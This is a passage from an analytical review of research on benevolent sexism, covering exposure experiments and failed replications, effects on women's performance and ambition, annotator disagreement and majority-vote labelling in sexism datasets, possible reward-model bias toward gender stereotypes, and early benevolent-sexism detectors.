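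Women did worse on such tests after the benevolent message than after the hostile one. In their first two experiments, Dardenne and colleagues ruled out explanations based on how sexist the women found the message, how pleasant they found the situation and how motivated they were. An unrequested offer of help might be unsettling in itself, so the third experiment included complementary gender differentiation, which praises women's special virtues without offering them anything, and performance still suffered. In the fourth experiment, the women's intrusive thoughts about their own competence statistically accounted for the whole effect. Identifying strongly with other women protected women against hostile sexism but not against benevolent sexism.

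The proposed explanation is that benevolent sexism makes women doubt their ability, and that suppressing these doubts takes up working memory (the limited capacity for holding information in mind) that they need for the test. On this account, a woman can attribute an insult to the speaker's prejudice, but a kind offer of help doesn't seem prejudiced, so she starts to wonder whether she is up to the job. The same Belgian group later found that women students worked more slowly after benevolent remarks than after hostile ones, had more intrusive thoughts about being incompetent, and more readily recalled times when they had felt incompetent. That experiment had only 45 participants across three conditions.

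Grilli and colleagues tried to reproduce the first of the four experiments with 85 Italian women and did not find the effect. Average scores on the same test were 4.36 after the benevolent message, 4.89 after the hostile one and 3.78 after the neutral one, differences that could easily arise by chance (p = .56). The benevolent group scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher than the neutral group, but with about thirty women per group, the margin of error is roughly half a standard deviation either way. The result is therefore evidence against a large loss of performance but is compatible with a modest one.

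Before the test, the Italian women wrote a short account of the interview for a close friend, a change to the procedure that may have affected the results. Grilli and colleagues report that the women recognised both messages as sexist, and suggest that this let them blame any failure on the interviewer rather than themselves. If so, the original effect depends on women not noticing the sexism, and it should weaken wherever people learn to spot it.

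The accounts to a friend seemed to contain more spelling and grammar mistakes when the writer had encountered a sexist message. Grilli and colleagues had not planned to test this, so they ran a second study, with 114 women, to check it. In both studies, the sexist messages made women perceive more sexism, and women who perceived more sexism made more mistakes. For the benevolent message, this indirect effect was uncertain in the first study (p = .075) and clearer in the second (p = .023). But the measure was a raw count of errors, and women with an offensive interview to describe may simply have written more. The result also fits poorly with the original theory, because the harm here comes from noticing the sexism.

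Similar mechanisms are also in doubt. Stereotype threat is the idea that awareness of a negative stereotype hampers people's performance, again because worry interferes with thought. *Study fails to find any evidence of 'stereotype threat'* (Dolan, 2018) describes an experiment that found no significant harm to women's mathematics or to their inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response. Self-objectification, in which a woman views her own body as an observer would, was also supposed to drain working memory, but *Can being objectified affect women's cognitive ability* (Dolan, 2024) reports new research that casts doubt on this. This research did not test benevolent sexism, but it is a reason to treat the performance effect as unsettled until someone repeats the Belgian experiments exactly, with several hundred women.

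### Self-image and the status quo

Other experiments looked at how women see themselves. Manuela Barreto and colleagues found in 2010 that Dutch women students who met benevolent sexism described themselves more in terms of relationships, and less in terms of tasks and achievement, than those who met hostile sexism. Their first two experiments had 62 and 100 participants. A third, with 79, found more damage when the women expected to work with the man who had expressed the views. *The Impact of Sexism on Leadership in Female-Male Climbing Dyads* (Kulich, de Lemus and Montañés, 2020) reports that these women expected him to lead better than they would. It also describes an experiment by Rollero and Fedi in which women only read about a public opinion survey. Those who read that the public held benevolently sexist views had lower leadership ambitions than those who read that it held hostile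 sexist views.

The third Dutch experiment compared women who expected to work with the man to women who did not. The other comparisons are with hostile sexism, so a difference could mean that hostile sexism raised women's ambition rather than that benevolent sexism lowered it. If women normally score 4 on a scale of ambition, an insult provokes them into scoring 5, and a patronising compliment has no effect, then women who receive the compliment will score lower than women who are insulted, even though the compliment did not reduce their ambition.

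Kulich and colleagues found signs of such provocation among alpine climbers. The leader of a climbing pair goes up first and risks a long fall, while the leader's rope protects the follower. The climbers read descriptions of possible partners and reported how much they would want to lead. Women who rejected hostile sexism wanted to lead most with a hostile man, less with one who mixed hostility and benevolence, and least with a purely benevolent one. Women who endorsed benevolent sexism also wanted to lead less with benevolent men than with hostile ones. Some of the difference between hostile and benevolent partners may therefore reflect women standing up to hostile men. Testing whether a benevolent message does harm requires comparing it with a neutral one.

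In *Exposure to Benevolent Sexism and Complementary Gender Stereotypes* (2005), Jost and Kay studied system justification, the tendency to see existing social arrangements as fair. In their first experiment, with 51 men and 49 women recruited around Stanford University, some participants rated whether traits such as "warm" and "moral" applied more to women or to men. All participants then rated the fairness of relations between the sexes on a nine-point scale. Women averaged 4.61 if they had rated these traits first and 3.73 if they had not. This difference is large, about one standard deviation, and it brought the women up to the men's level. Rating the traits did not change the men's answers.

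The second experiment had 116 women and 99 men and used four benevolent statements from the ASI. Half of the participants who saw statements rated how clearly they were worded, as if proofreading, and the other half rated how much they agreed with them. Women then rated American society as fairer if they had seen the benevolent statements (5.14) than if they had seen flattering but unstereotypical ones (3.88), such as the claim that women are more creative than men. The rating task made no difference, so the statements did not need the reader's agreement to have an effect.

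That was the only significant difference among the women's groups. Women who read the benevolent statements did not score reliably higher than women who read no statements, which is the most relevant comparison for a chatbot's occasional compliment. The more general test of whether the statements affected women differently from men narrowly missed significance (p = .06).

Jost and Kay explain their results by arguing that society looks balanced and fair when each sex has its own strengths, so there seems to be no need to change it. A third experiment, with 64 adults in Colorado and Manitoba, supports this explanation. When participants had first read that women make better managers, reminders that *men* are assertive and competent made society seem fairer to both sexes. On this account, a phrase like "a woman's patience" makes society seem fair because the patience appears to make up for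 something else that women lack.

Seeing the system as fair could make women less inclined to protest. Kulich and colleagues cite Becker and Wright (2011) among the evidence that women contest hostile justifications more easily than benevolent ones. In two of Becker and Wright's experiments, with 99 and 92 participants, benevolent sexism lowered women's engagement in collective action and hostile sexism raised it. Women exposed to benevolent sexism saw relations between the sexes as fairer and saw more advantages in being a woman, and these two beliefs statistically explained the drop. Two smaller experiments, with 68 and 37 participants, manipulated the beliefs directly, and women's intentions to act fell as predicted. Manipulating the beliefs gives better evidence of a causal chain than the statistical analysis alone, but the samples are small and women who intend to protest may not do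 so.

Exposure does not always push women toward the stereotype. In *Exposure to Sexism Can Decrease Implicit Gender Stereotype Bias*, Ramos, Barreto and colleagues (2016) asked 60 women and 55 men in Portugal to memorise sentences paired with photographs. The sentences came from the benevolent or the hostile half of the ASI, or described flowers. Participants then took an Implicit Association Test, which measures how much faster people sort words when the pairings fit a stereotype (women with warmth, men with competence) than when they do not.

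Women who had memorised either kind of sexist sentence showed about half as much bias (0.27) as women who had read about flowers (0.53). Because flowers are associated with women, a second experiment, with 167 people, used photographs of keys as the comparison instead. Women again showed less bias after exposure to sexism. Men's bias did not change reliably in either experiment.

Ramos and colleagues interpret this as resistance, with women motivated to prove the sexist view wrong. The result is hard to reconcile with any claim that women simply absorb benevolent messages. But a fast sorting task on a computer is very different from deciding whether to apply for a job, and resisting a stereotype could still take effort. The Portuguese women also saw blunt, general statements, such as that a man is incomplete without a woman's love, which gave them more to resist than a compliment in a work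 email would.

### Harm that passes through other people

A patronising text can also harm a woman who never reads it. *Benevolent and hostile sexism in a shifting global context* (Barreto and Doyle) reviews research in which people who watched a female job candidate receive benevolently sexist treatment judged her less competent and less suitable for hiring. People also judge a woman less competent when a colleague helps her by doing the task for her, whether or not she asked for help.

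This route to harm seems to me the most relevant to generated text. References, appraisals and introductions exist to influence third parties, so the first-person reaction is irrelevant here.

A woman may never see a recommendation letter that praises her kindness at the expense of her engineering skill, so she cannot resist it, and her own performance does not affect the outcome.

*A Crisis of Competence* (Cassidy and Krendl, 2019) suggests how people can praise a woman while expecting less of women. In the study, 189 American adults evaluated a woman running for the Senate, comparing her either with other women or with men. People higher in benevolent sexism rated her as more competent when the comparison was with women. "Very capable" may therefore mean "very capable for a woman", and an employer reading a reference cannot tell which standard the writer used.

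### Correlations with endorsement

Much of the remaining literature studies people who agree with benevolent sexism. Barreto and Doyle conclude from it that all forms of sexism have negative effects on women, and they list associations with blaming victims of acquaintance rape, opposing abortion and steering girls toward the arts. These associations matter, but they and the national surveys of sexism and inequality provide little evidence about how reading a benevolently sexist paragraph affects someone.

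Causation can also run the other way. Barreto and Doyle cite research in which having more children predicted stronger benevolent sexism two years later, but benevolent sexism did not predict having more children. People may adopt these beliefs to justify how they already live. If so, changing what people read would reduce benevolent sexism less than changing how they divide the work at home.

Studies of women's everyday experiences, which are also correlational, suggest that the components of benevolent sexism differ. In one study that Barreto and Doyle describe, women who encountered more protective paternalism had more self-doubt and lower self-esteem, while the opposite was true of women who encountered more complementary gender differentiation. Praising a woman's patience may therefore affect her differently from advising her not to work on an oil platform, and a single score for benevolent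 sexism would hide this difference.

Findings on female political candidates are mixed. Dolan (2026), in *Sexism is often a stronger predictor of political attitudes*, reports on Michał Gulczyński's review of 97 studies, 75 of which covered only American voters. Hostile sexism consistently predicted voting against women, but benevolent sexism did not do so reliably. Some female candidates gained favour among benevolent sexists after they were aggressively attacked, perhaps because they then seemed to need protection.

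Cassidy and Krendl studied 57 students, mostly women, during the 2016 presidential election. Those higher in benevolent sexism pictured Hillary Clinton as more competent, yet they opposed Donald Trump's candidacy less and were happier when he won. The sample is too small to settle much about an election, but the results show that a favourable view of a woman does not necessarily lead to support for her.

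### Why many women like it

Many women find benevolent sexism attractive. According to Barreto and Doyle, women rate benevolently sexist male strangers as more likeable and more sexually attractive than either hostile men or men who are not sexist. Pelin Gul and Tom Kupfer found that women preferred benevolent men while recognising that such men could be patronising and undermining. A plausible reason is that benevolence signals a willingness to protect, provide and commit, so it is hard to dismiss the preference as a failure to understand what these men offer.

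Benevolent sexism has other benefits. Women who endorse it see society as fairer and report greater satisfaction with life. Judges tend to give women shorter prison sentences than men for the same crime, which Barreto and Doyle attribute partly to the belief that women are weaker. A partner's benevolent attitudes can reassure women who feel insecure in the relationship, at least while the couple has little conflict.

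A critic can accept all this and still argue that benevolent sexism does harm, since people often want things that harm them, and something that benefits one woman can reinforce a stereotype that harms others. But the preference studies do limit that conclusion. They concern partners, who can offer commitment in return for deference, whereas a chatbot that advises a woman to turn down a job can't offer her this. But a woman who asks it for a chivalrous love letter may be making an informed choice.

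### From a person's words to a model's

In the exposure experiments above, no women read a message that they believed a language model had written. The third premise is therefore an inference, and its strength depends on why the messages affected the women who read them.

If women worry because someone with power over them seems to doubt their ability, a chatbot should have less effect than a recruiter, because it does not decide whom to hire and a reader can dismiss its remarks as a machine's. Barreto's third Dutch experiment supports this view, since the damage was greater when women expected to work with the source of the sexism. But people also work with chatbots, sometimes for hours a day, and may come to treat them as colleagues, so the same result could support the opposite conclusion.

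If the messages work by bringing a stereotype to mind, the source should matter less. Jost and Kay's participants judged the wording of sentences on a questionnaire, with no recruiter or partner involved. A sentence in a chatbot's reply could plausibly have the same effect. Researchers could test this by giving women patronising or neutral feedback, labelling the same text as coming from either a manager or a chatbot, and then measuring the women's performance and ambition.

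The inference from human-written to model-written text is hardly needed when a person passes the text on. If Anna's manager pastes the paragraph about her gentle heart into an appraisal, Anna and the promotion committee will read it as the manager's opinion, so it can do the same harm as a letter the manager wrote.

The fourth premise, that wide use multiplies the effect, is partly arithmetic. Suppose a model writes ten million references for women in a year, one in a hundred makes its subject sound less able than she is, and each of those lowers her chance of an interview by one percentage point. About 1,000 women would then lose an interview, though no single letter would look seriously harmful. The total would be zero if the wording had no effect on employers.

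The calculation also needs to account for what people would have written themselves. If managers working alone would have patronised two women in a hundred, using the model has prevented the loss of about 1,000 interviews. Scale also makes corrections more effective, because a developer who improves one model improves every letter it writes from then on.

The effect of repeated exposure is harder to measure. The experiments recorded women's reactions to a single message, shortly after they encountered it. A woman who finds the same assumption in her career advice, her appraisal and her leaving card might come to believe it, stop noticing it, or grow impatient and resist it. The existing experiments give some support to both acceptance and resistance, so multiplying a laboratory effect by the number of users would not give a reliable estimate.

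### Wrong without effects

Some critics argue that portraying women as weaker or as made for narrower roles denies them equal standing, which is wrong in itself, whatever the consequences. Suppose a committee reads the paragraph about Anna, ignores it and promotes her, and she laughs when she hears about it. She could still reasonably complain that her employer had described her as someone to be spared hard work because she is a woman. This argument needs only the first of the four premises, so failed replications don't weaken it.

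Another objection is that demeaning someone usually requires a person to do it, and a language model may have no attitude to anyone. The speech act account partly answers this, because on that account a text is judged by what a competent reader would take it to be doing. Responsibility can then fall on the company that offers the model or the manager who sends the text, both of whom can read it first.

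A second objection is that many women enjoy such praise, and telling them that it demeans them is also a little paternalistic. The critic can reply that a person may be slighted without feeling slighted, as when colleagues quietly stop giving her difficult work. That reply is convincing when an appraisal includes such praise without anyone asking for it, but much weaker when a wife requests a poem for her own amusement, because treating her as an equal includes respecting her choice.

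The argument also doesn't establish how serious the wrong is. A developer who trains a model to avoid all chivalry may make it stiff with people who want warmth, or slow to offer protection to a woman in danger. To decide how much of this risk to accept, the developer needs to estimate how patronising sentences affect people.

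## Why readers and annotators often accept it

Women who complain publicly about sexism seldom complain about the benevolent kind. *Flattering to Deceive* (Hopkins-Doyle, Sutton and colleagues, 2018) examined a sample of posts from the Everyday Sexism Project, a website where women describe sexism they have experienced. Of the 248 posts the researchers could classify, 176 (71%) described hostile sexism and 55 described general discrimination or stereotyping. Only eight described benevolent sexism alone, and another five described both benevolent and hostile sexism. In one post describing benevolent sexism, a woman who worked in an oilfield warehouse wrote that male customers told her not to help with lifting in case she hurt herself.

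The posts alone can't show whether benevolent sexism is rare or whether women don't protest it. Hopkins-Doyle and colleagues therefore asked 252 British women how often men had treated them with benevolent or hostile sexism, and how often they had protested. The women recalled more benevolent than hostile treatment over the past year, with benevolent treatment including men offering to carry their bags because they were women. The difference did not appear for the past week or month, so only the yearly figure supports the claim that women experience benevolent sexism more often.

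The evidence on protest is stronger. Women complained less to friends and family about benevolent sexism than about hostile sexism. After the researchers adjusted for how often each kind occurred, women also complained about benevolent sexism less online and confronted the men less often. They liked the benevolent men more and thought these men liked women more, and this perceived warmth statistically explained the gap in complaints to friends and family. Memory may have exaggerated the gap, since people best remember incidents they have retold.

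In a third study, 219 women rated behaviours that the researchers described, so the ratings didn't depend on memory. The women found the benevolent behaviours far less sexist than the hostile ones, and the type of behaviour accounted for 65% of the variation in their ratings. But the examples were badly matched. One benevolent example was a man who insists on paying for his girlfriend's meals, and one hostile example was a man who calls women "bitches". The second is much more offensive as well as less warm, so the study can't separate the effect of warmth from that of severity. A fairer test would compare the paragraph about Anna with an equally mild criticism.

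### The mental picture of a sexist

An earlier experiment helps explain why warmth matters. In *The burden of benevolent sexism*, Barreto and Ellemers (2005) told 235 men and women that a sample of men or women had endorsed either hostile or benevolent sexist statements. Participants liked the benevolent group more and were therefore less likely to see its members as sexist. Barreto and Ellemers argue that people compare a suspected sexist with their mental picture of a sexist, which a likeable person doesn't match. The effect was largely independent of participants' emotional reactions to the statements, such as anger at the hostile ones.

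Likeability also affects what people assume about a person's other attitudes. Hopkins-Doyle and colleagues described a man called Mike to 296 Americans, who then filled in the ASI as they thought he would. Some read that Mike did benevolent things, such as going out of his way to hold heavy doors open for women. They expected him to score 1.45 standard deviations lower on hostile sexism than a comparison group did. They also expected him to support equality more and traditional roles less, although benevolent sexism rewards traditional roles.

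The comparison group's Mike was not an ideal baseline, because one of his three actions was calling a female colleague ignorant over her politics, and some of the difference may come from how bad that made him look. A later experiment with 211 people tested warmth more directly by describing men's attitudes to women as either warm or cold. Participants thought the warm men were higher in benevolent sexism but lower in the attitudes that actually accompany it.

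People confidently assume that a man who endorses chivalry is less likely to be hostile towards women, a mistake that Laurie Rudman and Janell Fetterolf call the "illusion of antagonism". Glick and colleagues found a weak positive correlation between the two attitudes among men, so a man who endorses chivalry is slightly more likely than other men to be hostile. The correlation is too weak to support a confident judgement about any one man.

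Not every study finds the illusion. In 2010, Gerd Bohner and colleagues showed women several profiles of men, and the women thought the man high in both kinds of sexism was the most typical. Hopkins-Doyle and colleagues reply that people may believe both attitudes are common without believing that one makes the other more likely.

People can also mistake a man's rejection of chivalry for hostility. In *Chivalry is far from dead*, a University of Waterloo thesis, Yeung compared how participants judged people who endorsed or rejected benevolently sexist beliefs. Participants thought a man who rejected them was more hostile to women, less supportive of professional women and more likely to commit domestic violence than a man who endorsed them. They judged a woman who rejected the same beliefs less harshly. If people expect chivalry as a sign of respect, a plain and fair paragraph about a woman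 may strike them as cold.

Women might accept benevolent sexism because they do not see what it implies, or because they see it and think the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Hopkins-Doyle and colleagues favour the first explanation, citing an experiment by Julia Becker and Janet Swim in which women who learned about the effects of benevolent sexism endorsed it less and found benevolent sexists less attractive. Some of those women may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Gul and Kupfer's results support the second explanation, because the women they studied recognised the drawbacks of the men they preferred. Both explanations could apply to the same woman, who might know that a man patronises her and still underestimate how hostile he is to other women.

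### What readers understand when someone asks

People who accept benevolent sexism can often say what it implies. In the Portuguese studies by Ramos and colleagues, participants understood both the hostile and the benevolent text to convey that women are less competent than men. The gap in conveyed competence averaged 0.55 standard deviations across the three studies. Male and female participants agreed about what the texts conveyed.

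Students thought the hostile text, unlike the benevolent text, portrayed women as colder than men (3.63 against 4.71 on the seven-point scale). When a text mixed both kinds of statement, they thought it portrayed women as neither warmer nor colder than men, but still less competent.

Ramos and colleagues told the participants to think carefully about the image of women that the text communicated, and let them reread it. Few people read a work email that carefully. A reader might easily recognise, if asked, that the paragraph about Anna makes her seem less capable, but still say that it isn't sexist because its author seems kind. Annotators' labels will therefore depend heavily on which question they are asked.

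### Guidelines, context and selection

If guidelines define sexism as abuse, an annotator who follows them will label the paragraph about Anna "not sexist". Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, faced this problem when they collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. They had to extend the definition used in *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (2023), a competition in detecting online sexism, to cover benevolent sexism and the denial of discrimination. Their guidelines gave "A woman is a jewel; a man must guard and protect her" as an example of benevolent sexism, and a comment calling someone a successful woman as an example of non-sexist praise.

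Another labelling scheme asks annotators whether a comment is positive, negative or neutral toward a gender group. Many people would call the jewel comment positive, so the guidelines of *GENDIS* (2026), a study of YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, separate stance from tone and count benevolent sexism as negative however pleasant it sounds. They also count a comment as negative if it contains both positive and negative material. Three annotators in each country labelled every comment, and their agreement, on a coefficient interpreted much like kappa, was .77 in India, .72 in Kenya and .47 in Nigeria. These figures cover all the labels, so they don't show how well the rule worked for benevolent comments, but they show that an explicit rule does not guarantee agreement.

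Some benevolently sexist comments may never reach annotators. Sexist comments are a small share of what people post, so researchers often use a program to find likely examples. Bazaid and Zubiaga had a language model screen 77,603 comments for "abuse, discrimination or negative stereotypes towards women", a description that could easily miss a flattering stereotype. They then oversampled the flagged comments, which made up 17% of all the comments but 42% of the sample. Most of the sample was still unflagged, which limits the loss, but nobody knows how many benevolent comments were missed because of the screening.

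Short texts are also hard for annotators and automatic classifiers to judge because they lack context, and the same praise can be kind in a card but damaging in a job reference. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 14 sexist comments that all four of their best systems had missed and found that six were sexist only given the video or surrounding discussion, which the systems had not seen.

Annotators still disagree a good deal even with better definitions and longer texts. For *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026), two annotators independently labelled parliamentary speeches. Their kappa was only 0.27 for benevolent sexism and 0.30 for hostile sexism, so they may have found parliamentary language hard to judge in general. Hopkins-Doyle's two coders agreed much more on benevolent sexism (0.68), probably because the women who wrote the posts had already described the events as sexist.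 However, there were so few benevolent posts that the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.46 and 0.89.

Condescension seems especially hard to classify. *Explaining Matters* (2025) examined how annotators chose among the detailed categories of the 2023 competition and found that, for texts in the category "condescending explanations or unwelcome advice", the three annotators chose three different labels 85.7% of the time. Some of them may have agreed that a text was sexist and differed only over the type. Even so, labels that agree so rarely are of little use for training a classifier.

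### Who the annotators are

Annotators who read the same guidelines can apply very different standards. In EXIST 2024, a collection of English and Spanish tweets, six people labelled each tweet. Among the 348 people who labelled the English tweets, the share of texts each person labelled "sexist" ranged from 10.5% to 93.0%, with a mean of 41.8%, according to *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2026).

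Each person labelled only about 57 tweets, and different groups of six labelled different tweets, so some variation is inevitable. If every annotator had the same 42% chance of calling any tweet sexist, about 95% of them would label between 29% and 55% of their tweets sexist. The actual rates range from about 10% to about 90%. Some groups may have received more sexist tweets than others, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide range.

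Mohammadi and colleagues sorted the annotators into three groups by their labelling habits. On average, the 75 annotators in the first group called 22% of tweets sexist, the 224 in the second called 44% sexist, and the 49 in the third called 64% sexist. Gender, age, ethnicity, education and country did not predict group membership, and some of the same researchers had earlier found that demographic characteristics explained only about 8% of the variation in sexism labels.

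Recruiting equal numbers of men and women will therefore not produce a balanced set of standards, and neither will recruiting only women, as the organisers of the 2023 competition did with their 19 annotators. An all-female panel may know more about online abuse, which seven of the 12 annotators who answered a survey had experienced, but it could still overlook benevolent sexism because many women also find it appealing.

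Annotators' attitudes may affect their labels more than their demographics do. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024) reports a study in which people relabelled two existing collections and completed psychological questionnaires. People who favoured social hierarchies, or who held neosexist attitudes (resentment of efforts to help women), labelled fewer items as sexist, while people with stronger right-wing authoritarian attitudes labelled more. This may be because authoritarians object to crude and disrespectful language, in which case they might flag insults but approve of chivalry. The study can't test this because it did not separate hostile from benevolent sexism.

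The Arabic annotators each applied a consistent standard, but their standards differed, so carelessness doesn't explain their disagreements. Bazaid and Zubiaga chose three native speakers of each dialect, two men and one woman. Each annotator labelled at least 95% of a set of clear test comments correctly. When the annotators labelled 96 comments a second time, they repeated their earlier label 93.4% of the time on average. Yet the share of comments that the three Moroccans called sexist ranged from about 33% to 55%.

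### What a majority vote removes

Most collections reduce the annotators' answers to a single label by majority vote, which can hide a great many individual judgements. Suppose that five people label a text and that each independently has a 40% chance of calling it sexist. The text gets the label if three, four or five of them do so:

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32

The number 10 is how many ways there are to choose which three annotators flag the text, and 5 is how many ways there are to choose which four do. If each annotator has an 80% chance of flagging it, as might happen with an open insult, the same calculation gives 0.94.

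Suppose five annotators independently judge 100 benevolently sexist texts and 100 sexist insults, and each has a 40% chance of flagging a benevolent text and an 80% chance of flagging an insult. A majority vote would label about 32 of the benevolent texts and 94 of the insults as sexist, turning a two-to-one ratio into nearly three to one. Adding annotators would widen the gap. With 15, the majority would flag only about 21 of the benevolent texts. A classifier trained on these labels would learn to treat most benevolent texts as not sexist, even though two in five annotators flagged them.

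The loss depends on every text having the same 40% chance of being flagged by each annotator. If half of the benevolent texts were fairly obvious, with a 70% chance, and the other half were faint, with a 10% chance, the average would still be 40%. But the majority would flag about 42 of the 100, because it would catch most of the obvious texts and miss nearly all the faint ones. Researchers therefore need the individual votes for each text, as well as the average, to know how many benevolent texts majority voting misses.

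Bazaid and Zubiaga kept each annotator's vote. Their annotators disagreed on 34.1% of the comments. In 16.1% of cases, only one of the three called the comment sexist, so a majority vote would record it as "not sexist". In another 18.1%, two did, and a majority vote would hide the third annotator's disagreement. When the researchers reviewed a set of classification errors, they found 19 derogatory generalisations about women that the majority had labelled "not sexist". For 14 of these, one annotator had objected, and a classifier that agreed with that annotator would be scored as wrong.

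The study's annotators labelled each comment only "sexist" or "not sexist", without recording the type of sexism, so nobody can calculate how often they disagreed about benevolent comments. The closest evidence comes from mistakes by two small language models that Bazaid and Zubiaga trained on the labels. Both models missed 73 sexist comments that GPT-5.6 Terra, a much larger model from OpenAI, identified. Of these, 20 were prescriptive or benevolent statements about gender roles, such as a comment that a wife's duty is to obey and to bring up the children.

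At least two annotators had recognised the sexism in each of those 20 comments, so the errors were the classifiers' rather than the annotators'. A single researcher sorted the errors into types and looked only at errors, so the share of benevolent comments that the classifiers missed is also unknown. Any benevolent comments that most annotators accepted would be hidden among those labelled "not sexist".

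A dataset can preserve disagreement by recording the share of annotators who called each text sexist. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained models to predict that share, so a comment that two of three annotators called sexist had a target of two-thirds. The models' predictions moved closer to the annotators' votes on disputed comments but mostly further away on unanimous ones, apparently because all the predictions had become less extreme. The models were also poor at identifying which comments people would dispute. Keeping the votes is still worthwhile because researchers can calculate a majority from them later but can't recover individual judgements from a majority.

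### Are the annotators right?

The argument so far assumes that annotators who accept a benevolently sexist text have missed something. A critic could reply that the annotators are right and that psychologists define "sexist" too broadly. Words mean what competent speakers use them to mean, and many speakers reserve "sexist" for contempt or unfair treatment. On this view, Barreto and Ellemers' participants applied the ordinary concept correctly, because it excludes a likeable person who praises women. Hopkins-Doyle and colleagues assume that the theory is right about what counts as sexist when they say that people "misunderstand" benevolent sexism.

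The critic has a point about the word, because researchers can define a technical term but can't require everyone else to adopt it. But the everyday meaning doesn't require contempt either, since most people would call "impressive for a girl" sexist even when the speaker means it kindly. People also make factual mistakes that don't depend on definitions, such as concluding that chivalrous Mike must be less hostile to women.

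The more important reply is that the content of a text is the same whatever we call it. An employer who interprets a reference the way Ramos and colleagues' participants interpreted the benevolent texts may reject the applicant. The critic can rightly answer that those texts packed several blunt statements into one paragraph, and that a passing compliment may not convey the same message. But a compliment that doesn't convey it would not meet the criterion for benevolent sexism in texts either, so an annotator who accepts it would be right by both the critic's standard and that criterion.

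Annotators could be asked separately whether a text suggests that women are weaker, less able or suited to narrower roles, and whether they consider it sexist. Annotators who disagree on the first question have read the text differently. If they agree on the first but disagree on the second, they differ over values or the meaning of "sexist", and more training in the guidelines is unlikely to reconcile them. It would also help to test the guidelines on clear cases, since Samory and colleagues found that crowdworkers made mistakes even on statements taken from sexism questionnaires.

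The remaining disputes can be hard to settle, as with religious advice. One Egyptian commenter told another woman that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women and not a choice. All three annotators labelled the comment "not sexist", but GPT-5.6 Terra labelled it sexist. Judged by the majority labels, the model wrongly flagged 35 comments of this kind, including 23 that the annotators had unanimously labelled "not sexist". The annotators did, however, apply the label "sexist" to comments that policed women's modesty.

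Bazaid and Zubiaga conclude that they can't tell from their data whether the model is biased against religious content or merely interprets gender norms differently from the annotators. A reader could reasonably take the hijab comment as a restriction on women or as a statement of religious duty between believers. The annotators' unanimity is good evidence of how the comment sounds to some people in that community, but three people aged 20 to 31 can't represent Egypt. A developer who moderates comments there would need a wider range of annotators, and would still have to decide whether local opinion should determine what counts as sexist.

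### Does training on human preferences reward it?

The same habits of judgement could affect how language models write. Many developers have people compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. They use these choices to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then train the language model to produce replies that score highly. If these raters like warm praise of women and don't recognise it as sexist, their choices could teach the model to write more of it. Yeung's results suggest that raters might also find a reply without chivalry cold or disrespectful, which would add to this effect.

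No study appears to have tested this conjecture for benevolent sexism. The nearest evidence concerns gender stereotypes in general. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) gave reward models pairs of short continuations, one that fitted a stereotype and one that contradicted it. Leading models rated the contradicting continuation higher when the stereotype concerned race or religion, but rated the stereotypical one higher when it concerned gender or occupation. Across 24 models, those with better scores on a standard benchmark tended to avoid racial and religious stereotypes more, but not gender stereotypes.

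Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, also found that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Neither study separates flattering stereotypes from insulting ones. The results also don't show that raters caused these preferences, because a reward model could have picked them up from its pretraining text.

Safety training might also suppress insulting stereotypes but leave flattering ones in place. *Redirected, Not Removed* reports that seven language models refused 13.6% of prompts that asked them to match a negative description to a racial group, but only 3.4% when the description was positive. The paper compares this to the way people overlook benevolent sexism. The comparison is loose, because benevolent sexism praises a lower-status group in ways that help keep it subordinate, while the positive descriptions the paper highlights favoured high-status groups, such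 as upper-caste Brahmins, whom models described as pure.

Raters may also want only the warmth. The rewritten toast to Ruth is as affectionate as the original without crediting her with "a woman's patience", and a rater might like it as much or more. If so, preference training would favour benevolent sexism only where the alternatives were colder. Researchers could test this by asking raters to choose between two equally warm replies that differ only in the sexist assumption, then adding a third that is fair but plain. If raters preferred the sexist reply to the plain one but not to the warm, fair one, developers could reduce the problem by including more warm, fair replies in the comparisons.

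## Labelled datasets and automatic detection

Measuring how often a chatbot patronises women may require checking a hundred thousand replies, far more than annotators can read. An accurate automatic detector could check them all. Researchers have been building detectors for benevolent sexism since 2017, mostly for social media posts, but the earliest ones scored well for reasons that had little to do with sexism.

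### The first dataset

Before 2017, programs for detecting sexism were mostly designed to find insults. Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy had published about 16,000 tweets labelled as racist, sexist or neither, and the sexist ones were hostile. In *When does a Compliment become Sexist?*, Jha and Mamidi (2017) collected examples of benevolent sexism. They searched Twitter for phrases and hashtags that they associated with it, including "like a man", "smart for a girl", "love of a woman" and #womensday, and found 95,292 tweets. They kept the 7,205 that showed protective paternalism, complementary gender differentiation or heterosexual intimacy.

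Most of these were retweets, and only 712 were unique. Each benevolent tweet therefore appeared about ten times on average, compared with 1.5 times for the hostile tweets in Waseem and Hovy's collection. Jha and Mamidi suggest that people share benevolent sexism more because it seems harmless, noble or even romantic. The difference may also reflect how the tweets were collected, since the two sets came from different searches and a hashtag like #womensday brings in slogans that people tend to share.

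Three 23-year-olds checked the unique tweets and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.74. They saw only tweets that Jha and Mamidi had already picked out, so their agreement is no evidence of what the search missed. Some of the choices are also debatable. One example of complementary gender differentiation is "It's so good that I thought your brother wrote it!", which is condescending but doesn't credit women with any special virtue.

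Jha and Mamidi also measured each tweet's sentiment (how positive or negative its tone is) with a program that adds up scores for its phrases. The program rated 83% of the benevolent tweets as positive and 86% of the hostile ones as negative. Since they had defined the benevolent class as sexist tweets with a positive tone, this result mainly confirms that they followed their definition.

They then trained classifiers to sort tweets into benevolent, hostile and other. The table gives results for two of them, a support vector machine (SVM) and a neural network. The SVM here weighed the words in a tweet ignoring their order, while the neural network processed them in sequence.

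| Class | Where the tweets came from | Unique tweets | SVM precision | SVM recall | SVM F1 | Neural network F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | Jha and Mamidi's searches | 712 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Hostile | Waseem and Hovy's collection | 2,254 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
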